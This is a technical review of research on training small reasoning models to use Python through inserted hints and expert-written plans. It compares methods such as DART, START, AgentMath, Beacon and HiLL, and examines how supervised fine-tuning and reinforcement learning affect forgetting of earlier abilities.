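The team stopped every attempt at 16,384 tokens in both training and testing, a severe limit for the 4B model. Qwen, the Alibaba team that released the model, recommends allowing 81,920 tokens for hard mathematics. At that limit, Qwen reports that the model scores 81.3% on AIME 2025 before DART training. In the DART comparison, the same model scores 46.4%. On GPQA, where its traces are shorter, the two teams report almost identical scores, 65.8% and 66.0%. Most of the AIME gap therefore probably comes from attempts that ran out of tokens.

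Under the limit, RL can easily raise accuracy by making the model finish sooner. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained the same 4B model on text alone with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, using many moderately easy problems to encourage short solutions. In the first stage, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33% to 70% as fewer attempts hit the limit. With a limit of 42,000 tokens, the final model scored 70.0% and the untrained model 73.3%, a difference of one problem. Training had cut the average trace on this test from about 21,100 tokens to 9,400.

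Li and colleagues report neither trace lengths nor how many attempts hit the limit, so we can't separate this effect from better reasoning in DART. Code can also help a model finish in time by replacing pages of arithmetic with a few lines. That would help anyone who has to run the model under a tight limit, but it would not mean that DART can solve problems the untrained model couldn't solve with a higher limit. DART's 65.6% on AIME 2025 is well below the 81.3% that the untrained model reached without tools.

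### UTIR: encouraging early code without hints

UTIR starts with a prompt telling the model that it can write Python to support its reasoning. The model then trains by RL, and right attempts get a higher advantage if their first program comes early. For a right attempt $i$ that contains code,

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \text{clip}\Big(\delta\,\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\bar L},\; -kA_{\text{correct},i},\; kA_{\text{correct},i}\Big)$$

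where $p_i$ is the position of its first program, and $\bar p$ and $\bar L$ are the average position and the average length among the right attempts with code. The DART team used Lin and Xu's more cautious settings, $\delta = -2.0$ and $k = 0.7$.

Suppose a correct attempt has an ordinary advantage of 0.58 and runs its first program at token 1,000, while the average position is token 4,000 and the average length is 8,000 tokens. The bonus would be 0.75, but the clip reduces it to 0.41, for a total advantage of 0.99. If the attempt first ran code at token 5,000 instead, it would lose 0.25, leaving an advantage of 0.33. The clip ensures that a correct answer never gets a negative advantage, however late it first runs code.

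Lin and Xu first added the timing bonus to the reward, and training collapsed. They explain that when every attempt at a problem is correct, GRPO subtracts out the reward for correctness, so only the timing bonus is left. About half of the correct attempts then get a negative advantage just for running code later than average.

In their own experiments on Qwen3-8B, the corrected method moved the first program from about token 4,000 to token 1,000 and raised the number of rounds of code per problem from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't change noticeably. They inspected many attempts and found no trivial programs written just to earn the bonus. The DART team, however, report that they often saw empty tool use with their version of UTIR, such as a program with a single print statement. Neither team gives a count. Both observations could be correct, since the two sets of runs also differed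 in training problems and in how much code the models wrote. The DART team's UTIR models ran 8 to 12 programs per attempt on AIME.

The comparison weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for inserting hints, that prompts affect only the answer a reasoning model writes after thinking. Their model trained with a short prompt asking for programs did behave that way, but UTIR, which also relies on a prompt, produced nearly as many programs inside the reasoning trace as DART did. The bonus applies only to correct attempts that already contain code, so UTIR's longer prompt must have led to some programs from the start. Hints are one way to get a model to use code while it thinks, but it can also learn to do so through RL from a few programs it writes without hints.

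### What the ablations show

The team removed or changed parts of DART and retrained the 4B model each time. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with text-only RL for comparison.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Programs per attempt, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 73.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 10.7 |
| Larger tree | 73.6 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 10.6 |
| GRPO-style advantage | 70.6 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 6.8 |
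| Random positions | 66.8 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 9.8 |
| Text-only RL | 69.2 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

With hints at random positions, the model does worse on all three tests than with no hints. On GPQA it scores nearly five points below the untrained model. It runs almost as many programs as the full version of DART, so the number of programs can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that the position of a hint matters during training, a question that START left open.

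The ablation doesn't show why DART's positions are better. DART considers only the ends of clauses, but the description of the random version mentions only the rule about the last 20%. If random hints could land in the middle of a sentence, some of the damage may come from broken sentences rather than low entropy. Comparing high-entropy clause ends with random clause ends would settle this. It would also be useful to compare DART with START's rule of inserting hints after "Wait" or "Alternatively", which takes almost no computation to apply.

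The tree advantage matters too. With a GRPO-style advantage instead, inserting hints is hardly better than text-only RL, gaining 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on AIME 2025 but losing 1.2 on GPQA. Enlarging the tree to 15 endings, while still training on eight, makes little difference.

The team didn't test a tree that branches at the same positions without inserting hints. Such a tree would also give the model several tries from an uncertain point and compare the results, so it's unclear how much of DART's advantage over text-only RL comes from hints and code, and how much from branching.

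Li and colleagues offer another piece of evidence that hints help. At the start of training, for 36% of problems, at least one attempt with code was right while all the attempts without code were wrong. The share later rose to about 60%. The first figure is weak evidence, because each tree has six hinted attempts and only two plain ones. If every attempt at a problem had the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts were independent, this would happen with probability

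$$(1-p)^2\big[1-(1-p)^6\big]$$

which reaches 47% when $p$ is about 0.21. Useless hints could therefore have produced the initial 36%.

The later figure is above that maximum, so extra tries alone can't explain it. But by then the model was writing code without hints, and the team doesn't explain how it classified those attempts. If it counted them as tool use, some trees would have had few or no text-only attempts left that could succeed.

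### Why did START do so badly in the re-run?

START lowered the 4B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.2% to 44.3%, and the 8B model's from 64.2% to 35.8%, although it had improved both of the 32B models in the original work. The models retrained with START ran more programs than DART's, about 13 and 15 per attempt. The DART team found much of this code rigid and unhelpful, and sometimes misleading. In one example, the model wrote that it would check its approach in Python, then produced a program that printed nothing.

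The DART team blames supervised fine-tuning, arguing that a small amount of new data greatly distorted what the models had learned before. It also says RL is better at preserving earlier abilities, and other researchers have some evidence for this. But although the team says it followed START's default settings, its re-run differs from the method in the START preprint in many other ways.

| | START, original | START, re-run |
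|---|---|---|
| Base model | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-8B |
| Source problems | 40,000 mathematics, 10,000 programming | 2,795 mathematics |
| Final training traces | 50,000, at most one per problem | 11,360, about four per problem |
| First filter | Wrong without a hint, right with one | Right answer and use of code |
| Rounds of fine-tuning | Two | One |
| Learning rate | 0.000007 | 0.0001 |
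| Token limit in testing | 32,768 | 16,384 |

The START re-run used a learning rate 14 times as high as the original's and 1,000 times as high as DART's. With AdamW, the optimiser the team used for both DART and the re-run, the learning rate is the main factor in how far each training step moves the weights. The re-run also took more steps, at least 700 compared with about 440 for DART. It could therefore have changed the weights far more, so the comparison can't show whether the damage came from supervised fine-tuning or from the size of the steps.

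The data could also have caused damage. The models saw the same problems many times, because the data included several solutions to each of 2,795 problems and training made three passes through it. Both Qwen3 models generated traces for the re-run, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each model trained only on its own. If the team pooled the traces, each model was partly learning to imitate the other.

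Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4B model on tool-using traces with a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the re-run. Its accuracy with tools rose from 58.3% to 75.0% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, and rose slightly on BeyondAIME. These traces came from an entirely different model, so they should have done more harm than START's if unfamiliar text always ruined this model's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also allowed up to 80,000 tokens per attempt, which avoids most of the truncation in the DART comparison.

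DART also reports that early in fine-tuning, the models learned to call tools often, but the calls were repetitive or pointless, accuracy fell, and more attempts ran out of tokens. With further training, the calls became useful and accuracy recovered. The failed START re-run resembles the early phase and may have stopped during it, though the different learning rates make the stages hard to compare directly.

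So the re-run shows that START can fail badly on small reasoning models when used with little data and a high learning rate. It gives little evidence of how START would do on these models with its original settings. The DART team couldn't run the original code because the START team hadn't released it, but they could have tried several learning rates.

### Did DART preserve native reasoning?

Li and colleagues conclude that DART "successfully preserves the model's native reasoning capabilities". They base this on the scores in the main table, which all come from tests where the models had access to Python. The scores do show that DART avoided the collapse seen in the START re-run. Accuracy didn't fall on GPQA, which is outside the training subject, and pass@8 rose on every test, so there's no sign that the models could solve a narrower range of problems after training.

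But the model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only on tool-using traces also improved when tested with Python, even though it had become much less accurate without Python.

Lin and Xu offer somewhat better evidence for RL with tools in general, because they checked which problems a model gained and lost. They tested the original Qwen3-8B without tools and their RL-trained version with Python on 512 hard problems. With 256 attempts per problem, only the trained model solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the original solved another 1.8%. This suggests that RL with tools causes a model to lose little of what it could already do, but again only while the interpreter is running.

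DART may still work well without its interpreter, because the low learning rate probably limited how much the weights changed, and two of every eight training attempts had no inserted hint. But the prompt doesn't specify whether Python is available, so a model that has learned to start programs after an ordinary question may well do so when nothing can run them. When no result comes back, it might continue in words or make up a result.

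Testing this would only require rerunning the same benchmarks with the interpreter switched off. Cheng and colleagues ran this test after their RL stage, in which the model attempted each problem both with and without tools. Without tools, the final 4B model averaged 61.7% over five mathematics tests, compared with 58.2% for the original model, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 82.5% to 79.2%.

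## Expert models write the hints, and what each approach costs to scale, December 2025 to July 2026

The hints in START, CoRT and DART are general. A suggestion to use Python can elicit a skill the model already has, but it helps little when the model has no workable approach to the problem. Other researchers have used an expert model, usually stronger than the one in training, to write text for each problem. Some used it to rewrite finished traces before training, while others used it to supply hints during RL on problems that the model in training never solved.

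### AgentMath: rewriting finished traces

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, object to both earlier ways of making tool-use data for fine-tuning. They argue that START's traces compute too late and recheck too much, and that CoRT's annotation works but doesn't scale. Their own method starts from traces with no code in them:

1. Qwen3-30B rates the difficulty of problems from public collections on a scale from 0 to 10. The team keeps those above 5, which leaves 392,000.
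2. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solves the problems in plain text. Removing wrong answers leaves 346,000 traces.
3. Software cuts each trace into segments of 3,000 tokens. In each segment, DeepSeek-V3 replaces heavy calculations with code and a guess at what the code will print. It leaves easy arithmetic in words, so that the trained model doesn't come to depend on code for everything.
4. Software runs the code and replaces the guess with the real output.

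In START and CoRT, a model continues from the inserted text. Here, R1 had already written the rest of the trace after doing the calculation by hand, so the next sentence may quote a number that the program didn't print. Qwen3-32B therefore checks whether the program's real output fits the text around it. The team drops traces that fail this check or turns them back into plain text.

Other filters check the code itself. If a program fails, DeepSeek-V3 gets a limited number of attempts to write one that works, and if they all fail, the original text is restored. Rules on code length and structure remove programs too trivial to be worth running. After filtering for format, execution and final answers, 302,000 traces remained. The team also had DeepSeek-V3 diagnose and repair the errors in 30,000 traces with failed code, which produced another 14,000. The 316,000 finished examples average 8.3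 programs and 16,900 tokens each.

The CoRT team had found DeepSeek-V3 too imprecise for placing hints, but this task is probably easier. The calculation is already written out, and the filters discard most of the bad rewrites.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 examples to measure the effect of each step. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each refinement added to the ones above it.

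| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no code | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten, no refinement | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| + format repaired | 47.4 | 40.1 |
| + failing code replaced | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| + real outputs | 56.3 | 48.3 |
| + examples of fixing errors | 58.6 | 50.8 |
| + mask on interpreter output | 60.5 | 53.3 |

Unrefined rewriting was much worse than leaving the traces unchanged. Even with working code and real outputs, the rewritten data did slightly worse than plain text. It did better than plain text once the team added examples of fixing errors, and masking the interpreter's output increased the difference to between three and four points.

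The model with code extended its lead during RL. It reached 76.2% and 67.5% on the two tests after about 400 steps, while the text-only model needed about 1,600 steps to reach 68.7% and 57.5%. The RL reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for using code and 0.01 for each program, up to a limit. This favors using more programs, although Luo and colleagues present it as a reward for efficient tool use. A correct answer earns 1.40 with 30 programs and 1.11 with one.

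AgentMath offers little evidence about native reasoning because the team started from models with no training in long reasoning, so the traces had to teach them both to reason and to use code. Qwen's own thinking models of the same size, tested without tools, allow a rough comparison. The 30-billion-parameter AgentMath model, after fine-tuning and RL, beats its Qwen counterpart by 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.4 on AIME 2025. The 235-billion version, which had only fine-tuning, scores 0.8 and 1.5 points lower than its counterpart. A developer who already has a good thinking model might therefore gain little from this data, and could lose some ability without tools, as Cheng and colleagues' model did after fine-tuning on another model's traces.

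### Why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails

AgentMath leaves out every problem that R1 got wrong. Reinforcement learning has a similar blind spot, since GRPO gives every attempt at a problem an advantage of zero if they all fail. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$s = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For eight attempts, this probability is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.1, and 8% when $p$ is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the problems it rarely solves, even though it has the most left to learn from them.

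This wastes a lot of training data. In *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that their model could learn from only 40% to 50% of the questions in a batch. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a popular training set.

### Partial solutions in the trace and in the prompt

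Huang and colleagues' remedy, Hint-GRPO, gives the model the beginning of the solution. They trained models that read both images and text, mainly on geometry. The hints come from worked solutions already in the dataset, which GPT-4o split into steps. For each question, the model makes three groups of attempts: one with no hint, one with the first third of the solution and one with the first two-thirds. Training uses the first group that contains a correct answer, so the model gets only as much help as it needs.

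Software writes the hint into the trace as the opening steps of the model's output. The model continues from there, and the loss covers only the continuation. Huang and colleagues also tried putting the same hints in the prompt. Averaged over three geometry tests, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 44.6% after ordinary GRPO, 43.9% with hints in the prompt and 48.8% with hints in the trace. The team says prompt hints did worse because the model sometimes ignored them and started from scratch, and because the training questions no longer looked like the test questions.

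They also say that prompt hints severely degrade performance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Prompt hints scored 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO on one test and 1.7 and 2.6 points lower on the other two. The scores on the last test are consistent with it having 116 questions, so the 2.6-point loss is probably three questions.

Trace hints also make training differ from testing, because the model practises finishing solutions it couldn't have started, but has to start them itself in the test. The better scores suggest some of the practice carries over. But when Huang and colleagues gave every question the same share of its solution, a quarter helped while a half or three-quarters did harm, because the model could reach the answer with hardly any reasoning. Making two groups of attempts instead of one added 20.5% to the training time.

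*ADHint* (2025) extends the idea by using the question's difficulty to set how much of the solution to give as a hint. It also accounts for difficulty when computing advantages, and adjusts each token's gradient according to how well the text fits the model's own distribution. The hint seems to go into the output here too. Most of the tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers.

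In POPE, Qu and colleagues put the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed once into the prompt, with an instruction to continue from it. They train on the same problems with and without these hints, in equal parts. On a set of very hard training problems, RL with hints raised pass@16 to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% without them. Accuracy on HMMT 2025 was 37.8% with hints and 31.0% without. When the team added 1,000 easier problems to both training sets, the lead shrank to 3.4 points on HMMT and disappeared on AIME 2025.

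POPE also gives evidence for why the benefit carries over to problems without hints. In one version, the prompt told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the partial solution. The model then did better with hints but worse without them. Qu and colleagues conclude that when the model goes back over the given steps, it reaches points it could also reach by itself, so what it learns there remains useful without the hint.

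Fine-tuning on the same material clearly hurt performance. The team joined the partial solutions to the model's own successful continuations and trained on both parts, much as START trains on its hints. On AIME 2025, pass@1 fell from 48.1% to 38.1%, while pass@16 stayed at about 77%, so the model could still solve about as many problems in 16 attempts but did so less reliably. Training on complete human solutions lowered both figures, to 33.9% and 64.1%. START's hints are single sentences, which should disrupt a model less than the opening of a human proof.

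### Beacon: a stronger model writes the plan

Unlike Hint-GRPO and POPE, which need worked solutions, *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needs only final answers, because an expert model works out the solutions. The model it trains, based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, answers questions about images and can write Python to crop, rotate or measure them. If all eight of its attempts at a question fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro tries up to three times to solve it with code. If Gemini succeeds, it condenses its solution into a numbered plan that must not contain the answer. Software adds the plan to the prompt, and the model makes eight new attempts, which replace the failed ones.

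In one example, the task is to find all the hidden text in a picture of a spiral. The hint is to shrink the image to a tenth or a twentieth of its size. After shrinking it, the model could read the letters "CVPR". This is a good hint because the trick works on other images too.

Another hint reveals too much. The question shows a badminton match and asks for the new score if the shuttlecock lands inside a red circle. Part of the plan is to calculate the score "based on the out-of-bounds rule". This reveals whether the circle is in or out, the main thing the model had to find out from the picture, even though the hint doesn't include the score.

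The team combines hints with a reward that discourages unnecessary code. If at least one attempt in a group succeeds without code, correct attempts that use code earn 0.25 instead of 1. The table shows percent accuracy for different versions of the training.

| Training | 13 tests | 5 tests, tools available | 5 tests, tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.9 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| + GRPO | 57.1 | 52.3 | 51.4 |
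| + GRPO and reward | 57.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| + GRPO and hints | 57.6 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| + GRPO, reward and hints | 59.0 | 53.5 | 51.6 |

The base model scored 52.9% on the 13 tests, so fine-tuning accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain of 6.1 points. Hints added 0.5 points without the reward and 1.2 with it. Gemini probably contributed more through the fine-tuning data, for which it wrote all 15,705 traces with code. About 15% of the groups in RL had hints, and about 40% of the groups that had failed completely became useful for training.

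The last column gives scores with tools forbidden, a kind of test that START, CoRT and DART lack. The finished model scores 51.6%, compared with 49.8% for the base model in a separate evaluation, so there is no sign of lost ability. Adding hints to the version with the reward lowered this score by 0.7 points, which is too small a change to mean much. Less reassuringly, the model still wrote code in 77% of attempts on problems that it could reliably solve without code.

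### Deleting a hint after the attempt

Beacon includes hints in the prompt while the model attempts a problem. Wang and colleagues remove them for the update so that the model learns to produce the same solution from the question alone. This creates a mismatch, since the model generated the solution with the hint in the prompt, but the update treats it as a response to a prompt without the hint.

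GRPO normally handles small mismatches with a ratio of two probabilities, one from the model being updated and one from the model that made the attempt. For a hinted attempt, Beacon uses

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x^h, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question and $x^h$ is the question with the hint. The push on each token is multiplied by $w_t$. For ordinary attempts, the two prompts are the same and the ratio starts at 1.

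Suppose the hint suggests shrinking the image, and the first word of that idea has a probability of 0.8 with the hint and 0.02 without it. The ratio is 0.025, so in a successful attempt the word contributes only a fortieth of the update it otherwise would. In a failed attempt it contributes nothing, because GRPO's limit on the size of updates cuts off ratios this low. The words that depend most on the hint therefore affect the model least, though they are often the ones worth learning.

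Wang and colleagues could have left the hint out of the ratio's denominator as well. Every ratio would then start at 1, and improbable words would get full-sized updates, as they do when a developer fine-tunes a model on someone else's text. Keeping the hint in the denominator makes training more stable but slows the learning of new ideas. The correction is approximate, because it treats each token separately and ignores how unlikely the model was to reach that point without the hint. If an attempt refers to the hint, the model also learns to refer to a plan it hasn't been given.

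### HiLL: keeping the hint, and training its writer

The other option is to leave the hint in the prompt during the update. POPE does this, and so does *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the model in training writes its own hints. The model is then updated on the same prompt it saw during the attempt, but that prompt differs from those it gets after training, when it has to work without the hint.

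Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this gap by training the hint writer too. In their method, HiLL, the hint writer is a 4-billion-parameter model that receives the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four prompt hints. The main model attempts the question eight times with each hint. The hint writer's reward is higher when a hint leads to a mixture of right and wrong answers, and lower when the correct attempts depend heavily on the hint.

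For an attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ with hint $h$, Xia and colleagues define hint reliance as

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q+h) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)$$

If $\rho_c$ is the average over correct hinted attempts, and $p_h$ and $p$ are the success rates with and without the hint, they prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

For example, if the hinted success rate is 50% and the reliance is 3, the model must succeed at least 2.5% of the time without the hint. At exactly 2.5%, it would fail all eight attempts 82% of the time, which would make a solvable problem look impossible.

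The bound describes the model before the update, so it doesn't guarantee that training on the hinted attempts will help. The actual reward also divides reliance by the length of the attempt, so a reliance of 3 over 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 1%. The penalty therefore matters only if a hint changes the probabilities of many tokens.

The penalty does seem to help in practice. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the mathematics tests.

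| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Hints from an external teacher | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-written hints | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Xia and colleagues write that the external teacher's hints improve on GRPO, but both averages are slightly lower than GRPO's. A more capable hint writer is evidently not enough to improve on GRPO. HiLL leads GRPO by about three points, but each training step takes 3.8 times as long for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. The comparison gives every method the same number of steps, so it doesn't show what GRPO could have done with the extra time. The team also reports the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, which may inflate the results.

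With the penalty, the hints became shorter and contained less mathematics. For a problem about a moving line segment, one 18-word hint suggests writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating that parameter. Without the penalty, the writer used 108 words to set up the equations.

But the penalty doesn't always produce general advice. Another problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides 33 and 21 and other sides 10 and 14. Xia and colleagues cite HiLL's hint as an example of a conceptual strategy, but the hint includes the phrase "a result just above 25". The law of cosines gives exactly 25, so the hint is slightly wrong and nearly gives away the answer, yet it passed a check meant to reject leaks.

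### How much of a trace a model needs

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a thinking model's trace the ordinary instruct model needed as a hint. They split traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify", then gave the instruct model the question with the first episode, the first two episodes and so on, until it answered correctly. Because these hints go into a different model's input, the experiment tests the information in a trace, not the effect of interrupting one.

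The instruct model needed 27.5% of the episodes and 11.9% of the tokens. Between 36% and 50% of the problems required no hint, and another 23% to 33% required only a few episodes. Longer hints didn't always work better. In 68% to 75% of cases, the model succeeded with some number of episodes but failed with more. Fan and colleagues think later episodes can distract the model, and that a few key steps matter more than the total length.

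Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time regardless of hint length. After its first success, it has a 13% chance of succeeding at all of the next nine hint lengths, so most problems would show a relapse even if longer hints did no harm. Chance also makes short hints look more effective than they are. A model with a 10% success rate has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 25 tries. Several attempts at every hint length, including no hint, would show how much the episodes contribute.

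To shorten the thinking model's reasoning, the team used these measurements to fine-tune it on 1,000 of its own traces, each cut to the part that the instruct model had needed. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then used 34% fewer tokens on average over five mathematics tests. Its accuracy fell from 71.3% to 59.4% on AIME 2025 but rose from 10.3% to 20.5% on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The published AMO-Bench scores all match whole numbers of problems out of 39, which suggests a gain of four problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 27% to 35% fewer tokens, and their average accuracy stayed within a point of what it had been. So a trace can contain more reasoning than another model needs to reach the answer, but training the original model to stop at that point may still reduce its accuracy.

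Fan and colleagues also compared traces from the model itself with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a supposedly stronger teacher. After training on its own traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT, compared with 43.3% and 26.7% after training on R1's. Each test has only 30 problems, but the gap on HMMT is eight problems. These results are a reason to be cautious about using AgentMath's data to train a model that already has its own way of reasoning.

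### What each approach costs to scale

The table compares the work required by the five main methods for teaching tool use. All five also need problems whose answers software or another model can check.

| Method | Human input | Machine cost | Traces | To redo for a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | Six types of hint, a debugging template, some editing by hand | Plain and hinted attempts, then 16 attempts per problem; two rounds of fine-tuning | 12,000, then 50,000 | Hints and insertion rules |
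| CoRT | Repeated reading and correction of 30 traces | New attempts after each hint; sampling on 820 problems; fine-tuning | 30, then 830 | Annotation, the list of faults and the filter |
| DART | None beyond START's six hints | RL with eight endings per problem and a search for places to insert hints | No fixed set; 2,795 problems | Hints, if Python is no longer the right tool |
| AgentMath | Prompts and filtering rules | R1 solves 392,000 problems; DeepSeek-V3 rewrites about 1.7 million segments | 316,000 | Source traces, prompts and output checks |
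| Beacon | Prompts and a choice of 12 datasets, mostly with human labels | Gemini writes traces and hints; RL on 64 H200 GPUs | 45,705, then RL on 15,709 problems | Datasets, prompts and an expert that can solve the problems |

The estimate of 1.7 million segments comes from the average length of the finished traces. The trace counts are hard to compare directly because the traces serve different purposes. START and CoRT began with models that could already reason at length and needed to learn only a new behavior. AgentMath had to teach its model the reasoning as well, which helps explain why accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 27.2% with 2,000 examples to 78.4% with 300,000.

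Li and colleagues annotated 30 traces for CoRT, and rejection sampling turned them into 830 without any more annotation. Manual annotation can therefore scale, despite Luo and colleagues' complaint that it doesn't, because the human work for each habit stays the same however many traces the developer wants. If one trace took an hour, which is only a guess, annotating all 30 would take less than a week. That could easily be less work than writing and testing the prompts and filters for a pipeline like AgentMath's.

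This reply is largely right about habits. The annotations made CoRT's models less wordy, and the effect persisted after rejection sampling expanded the data. But rejection sampling also copies the gaps in the annotations. If the 30 annotated traces contain no example of a certain fault, the model gets no correction for it, and the filter won't screen for it. It is also unclear from CoRT whether people did the filtering. If they did, the human work would still grow with the data.

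Ready-made hints, like annotation, are a cheap starting point. When Li and colleagues, the DART team, re-ran START, they collected 11,360 traces by sampling ten times per question with six ready-made sentences. Their poor results show that a large number of traces doesn't guarantee a good model.

The reply works less well for problems that the model can't yet solve. Rejection sampling keeps only successful attempts, and a model with a 1% success rate has a 15% chance of producing one in 16 tries. More sampling therefore mostly adds examples of what the model can already do. AgentMath is similarly limited by what R1 can solve, since it discards the 46,000 problems that R1 failed. Expert hints during RL are the only method in the table designed for problems the model can't yet solve, but they raised Beacon's accuracy by only about a point. Wang and colleagues also list the cost of calling Gemini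 among the method's limitations.

Expert models also remove less human work than a reader might infer from the table. Hint-GRPO, POPE, HiLL and the October 2026 method SPLICE all use worked solutions. Competition mathematics has plenty of these, so the requirement adds little work there. In a field without them, someone would have to write the solutions, or the developer would need an expert model that can already solve the problems.

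## What training on inserted text costs the model: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most teams that trained models on hinted traces tested them only with Python available, so they could have missed a loss of other abilities. Researchers who study forgetting have tested for such losses, though in models trained on data without inserted hints. They find that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts often damages other abilities, while reinforcement learning on attempts the model generates during training does little damage.

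### Why unfamiliar text can do damage

When SFT raises the score of one token, it lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose a hint begins with a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. If the model's main alternatives are four words at about 0.25 each, each gets a downward push of about 0.25. If the model is almost certain to write one particular word, at 0.97, that word gets a push of 0.97. The same hint therefore weakens a likely word more when the model is confident in it than when the probability is spread over several words.

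*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies "confident conflicts", tokens that contradict the model's firm expectations, as a primary source of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. It adapts the loss to the model's uncertainty at each token. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes tokens by the model's uncertainty. Models tend to be certain about facts such as names and numbers, and uncertain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning can branch. A training term that encourages varied output did less harm to knowledge when the researchers applied it only to the most uncertain fifth of tokens.

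If this account is right, the position of a hint affects how much training on it harms the model. START's hints after "Wait" and DART's hints at uncertain clause endings should rarely appear where the model strongly predicts different text. CoRT's hint about tedious calculation is riskier because it can interrupt arithmetic at a point where the model gives the next digit a probability near 1. Nobody has measured this on hinted traces, so it remains a prediction.

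### How much SFT and RL forget

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls, using SFT or RL with different settings. They compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where the SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and even a small gain came with large losses on those benchmarks. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

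The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, measured on problems $x$ from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

$D$ is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model rarely writes what the original often wrote.

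A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why SFT tends to produce a larger $D$. The network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and for an even digit it may answer with any even number. Say it starts with a probability of 0.18 on each of the five even answers and 0.02 on each odd one. RL rewards every even answer, so the network can reach 99% accuracy by raising all five to 0.198, which gives a $D$ of about 0.14. An SFT dataset might label every even digit "0". To learn those labels, the network has to abandon four answers that were already correct. If it ends with 0.986 on "0" and is equally accurate, $D$ is about 3.7. (These probabilities are invented, but the labelling scheme is one that Shenfeld and colleagues used.)

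$D$ accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods in that experiment, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the digit experiment. SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose, from the possible correct labels, those that kept $D$ as small as possible. So RL usually causes less forgetting because it trains on answers that the model already gives, and it offers no special protection beyond that.

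RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate the effects of the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models only on their own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training. These models forgot about as little as models trained with GRPO. Models trained with a method that used wrong answers but took all its text from other sources forgot about as much as models trained with SFT.

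Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own correct answers, but it usually samples them once and then trains repeatedly on the same set. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reusing the samples in this way makes a difference. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The table gives this drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with the paper's estimate of $D$ in brackets.

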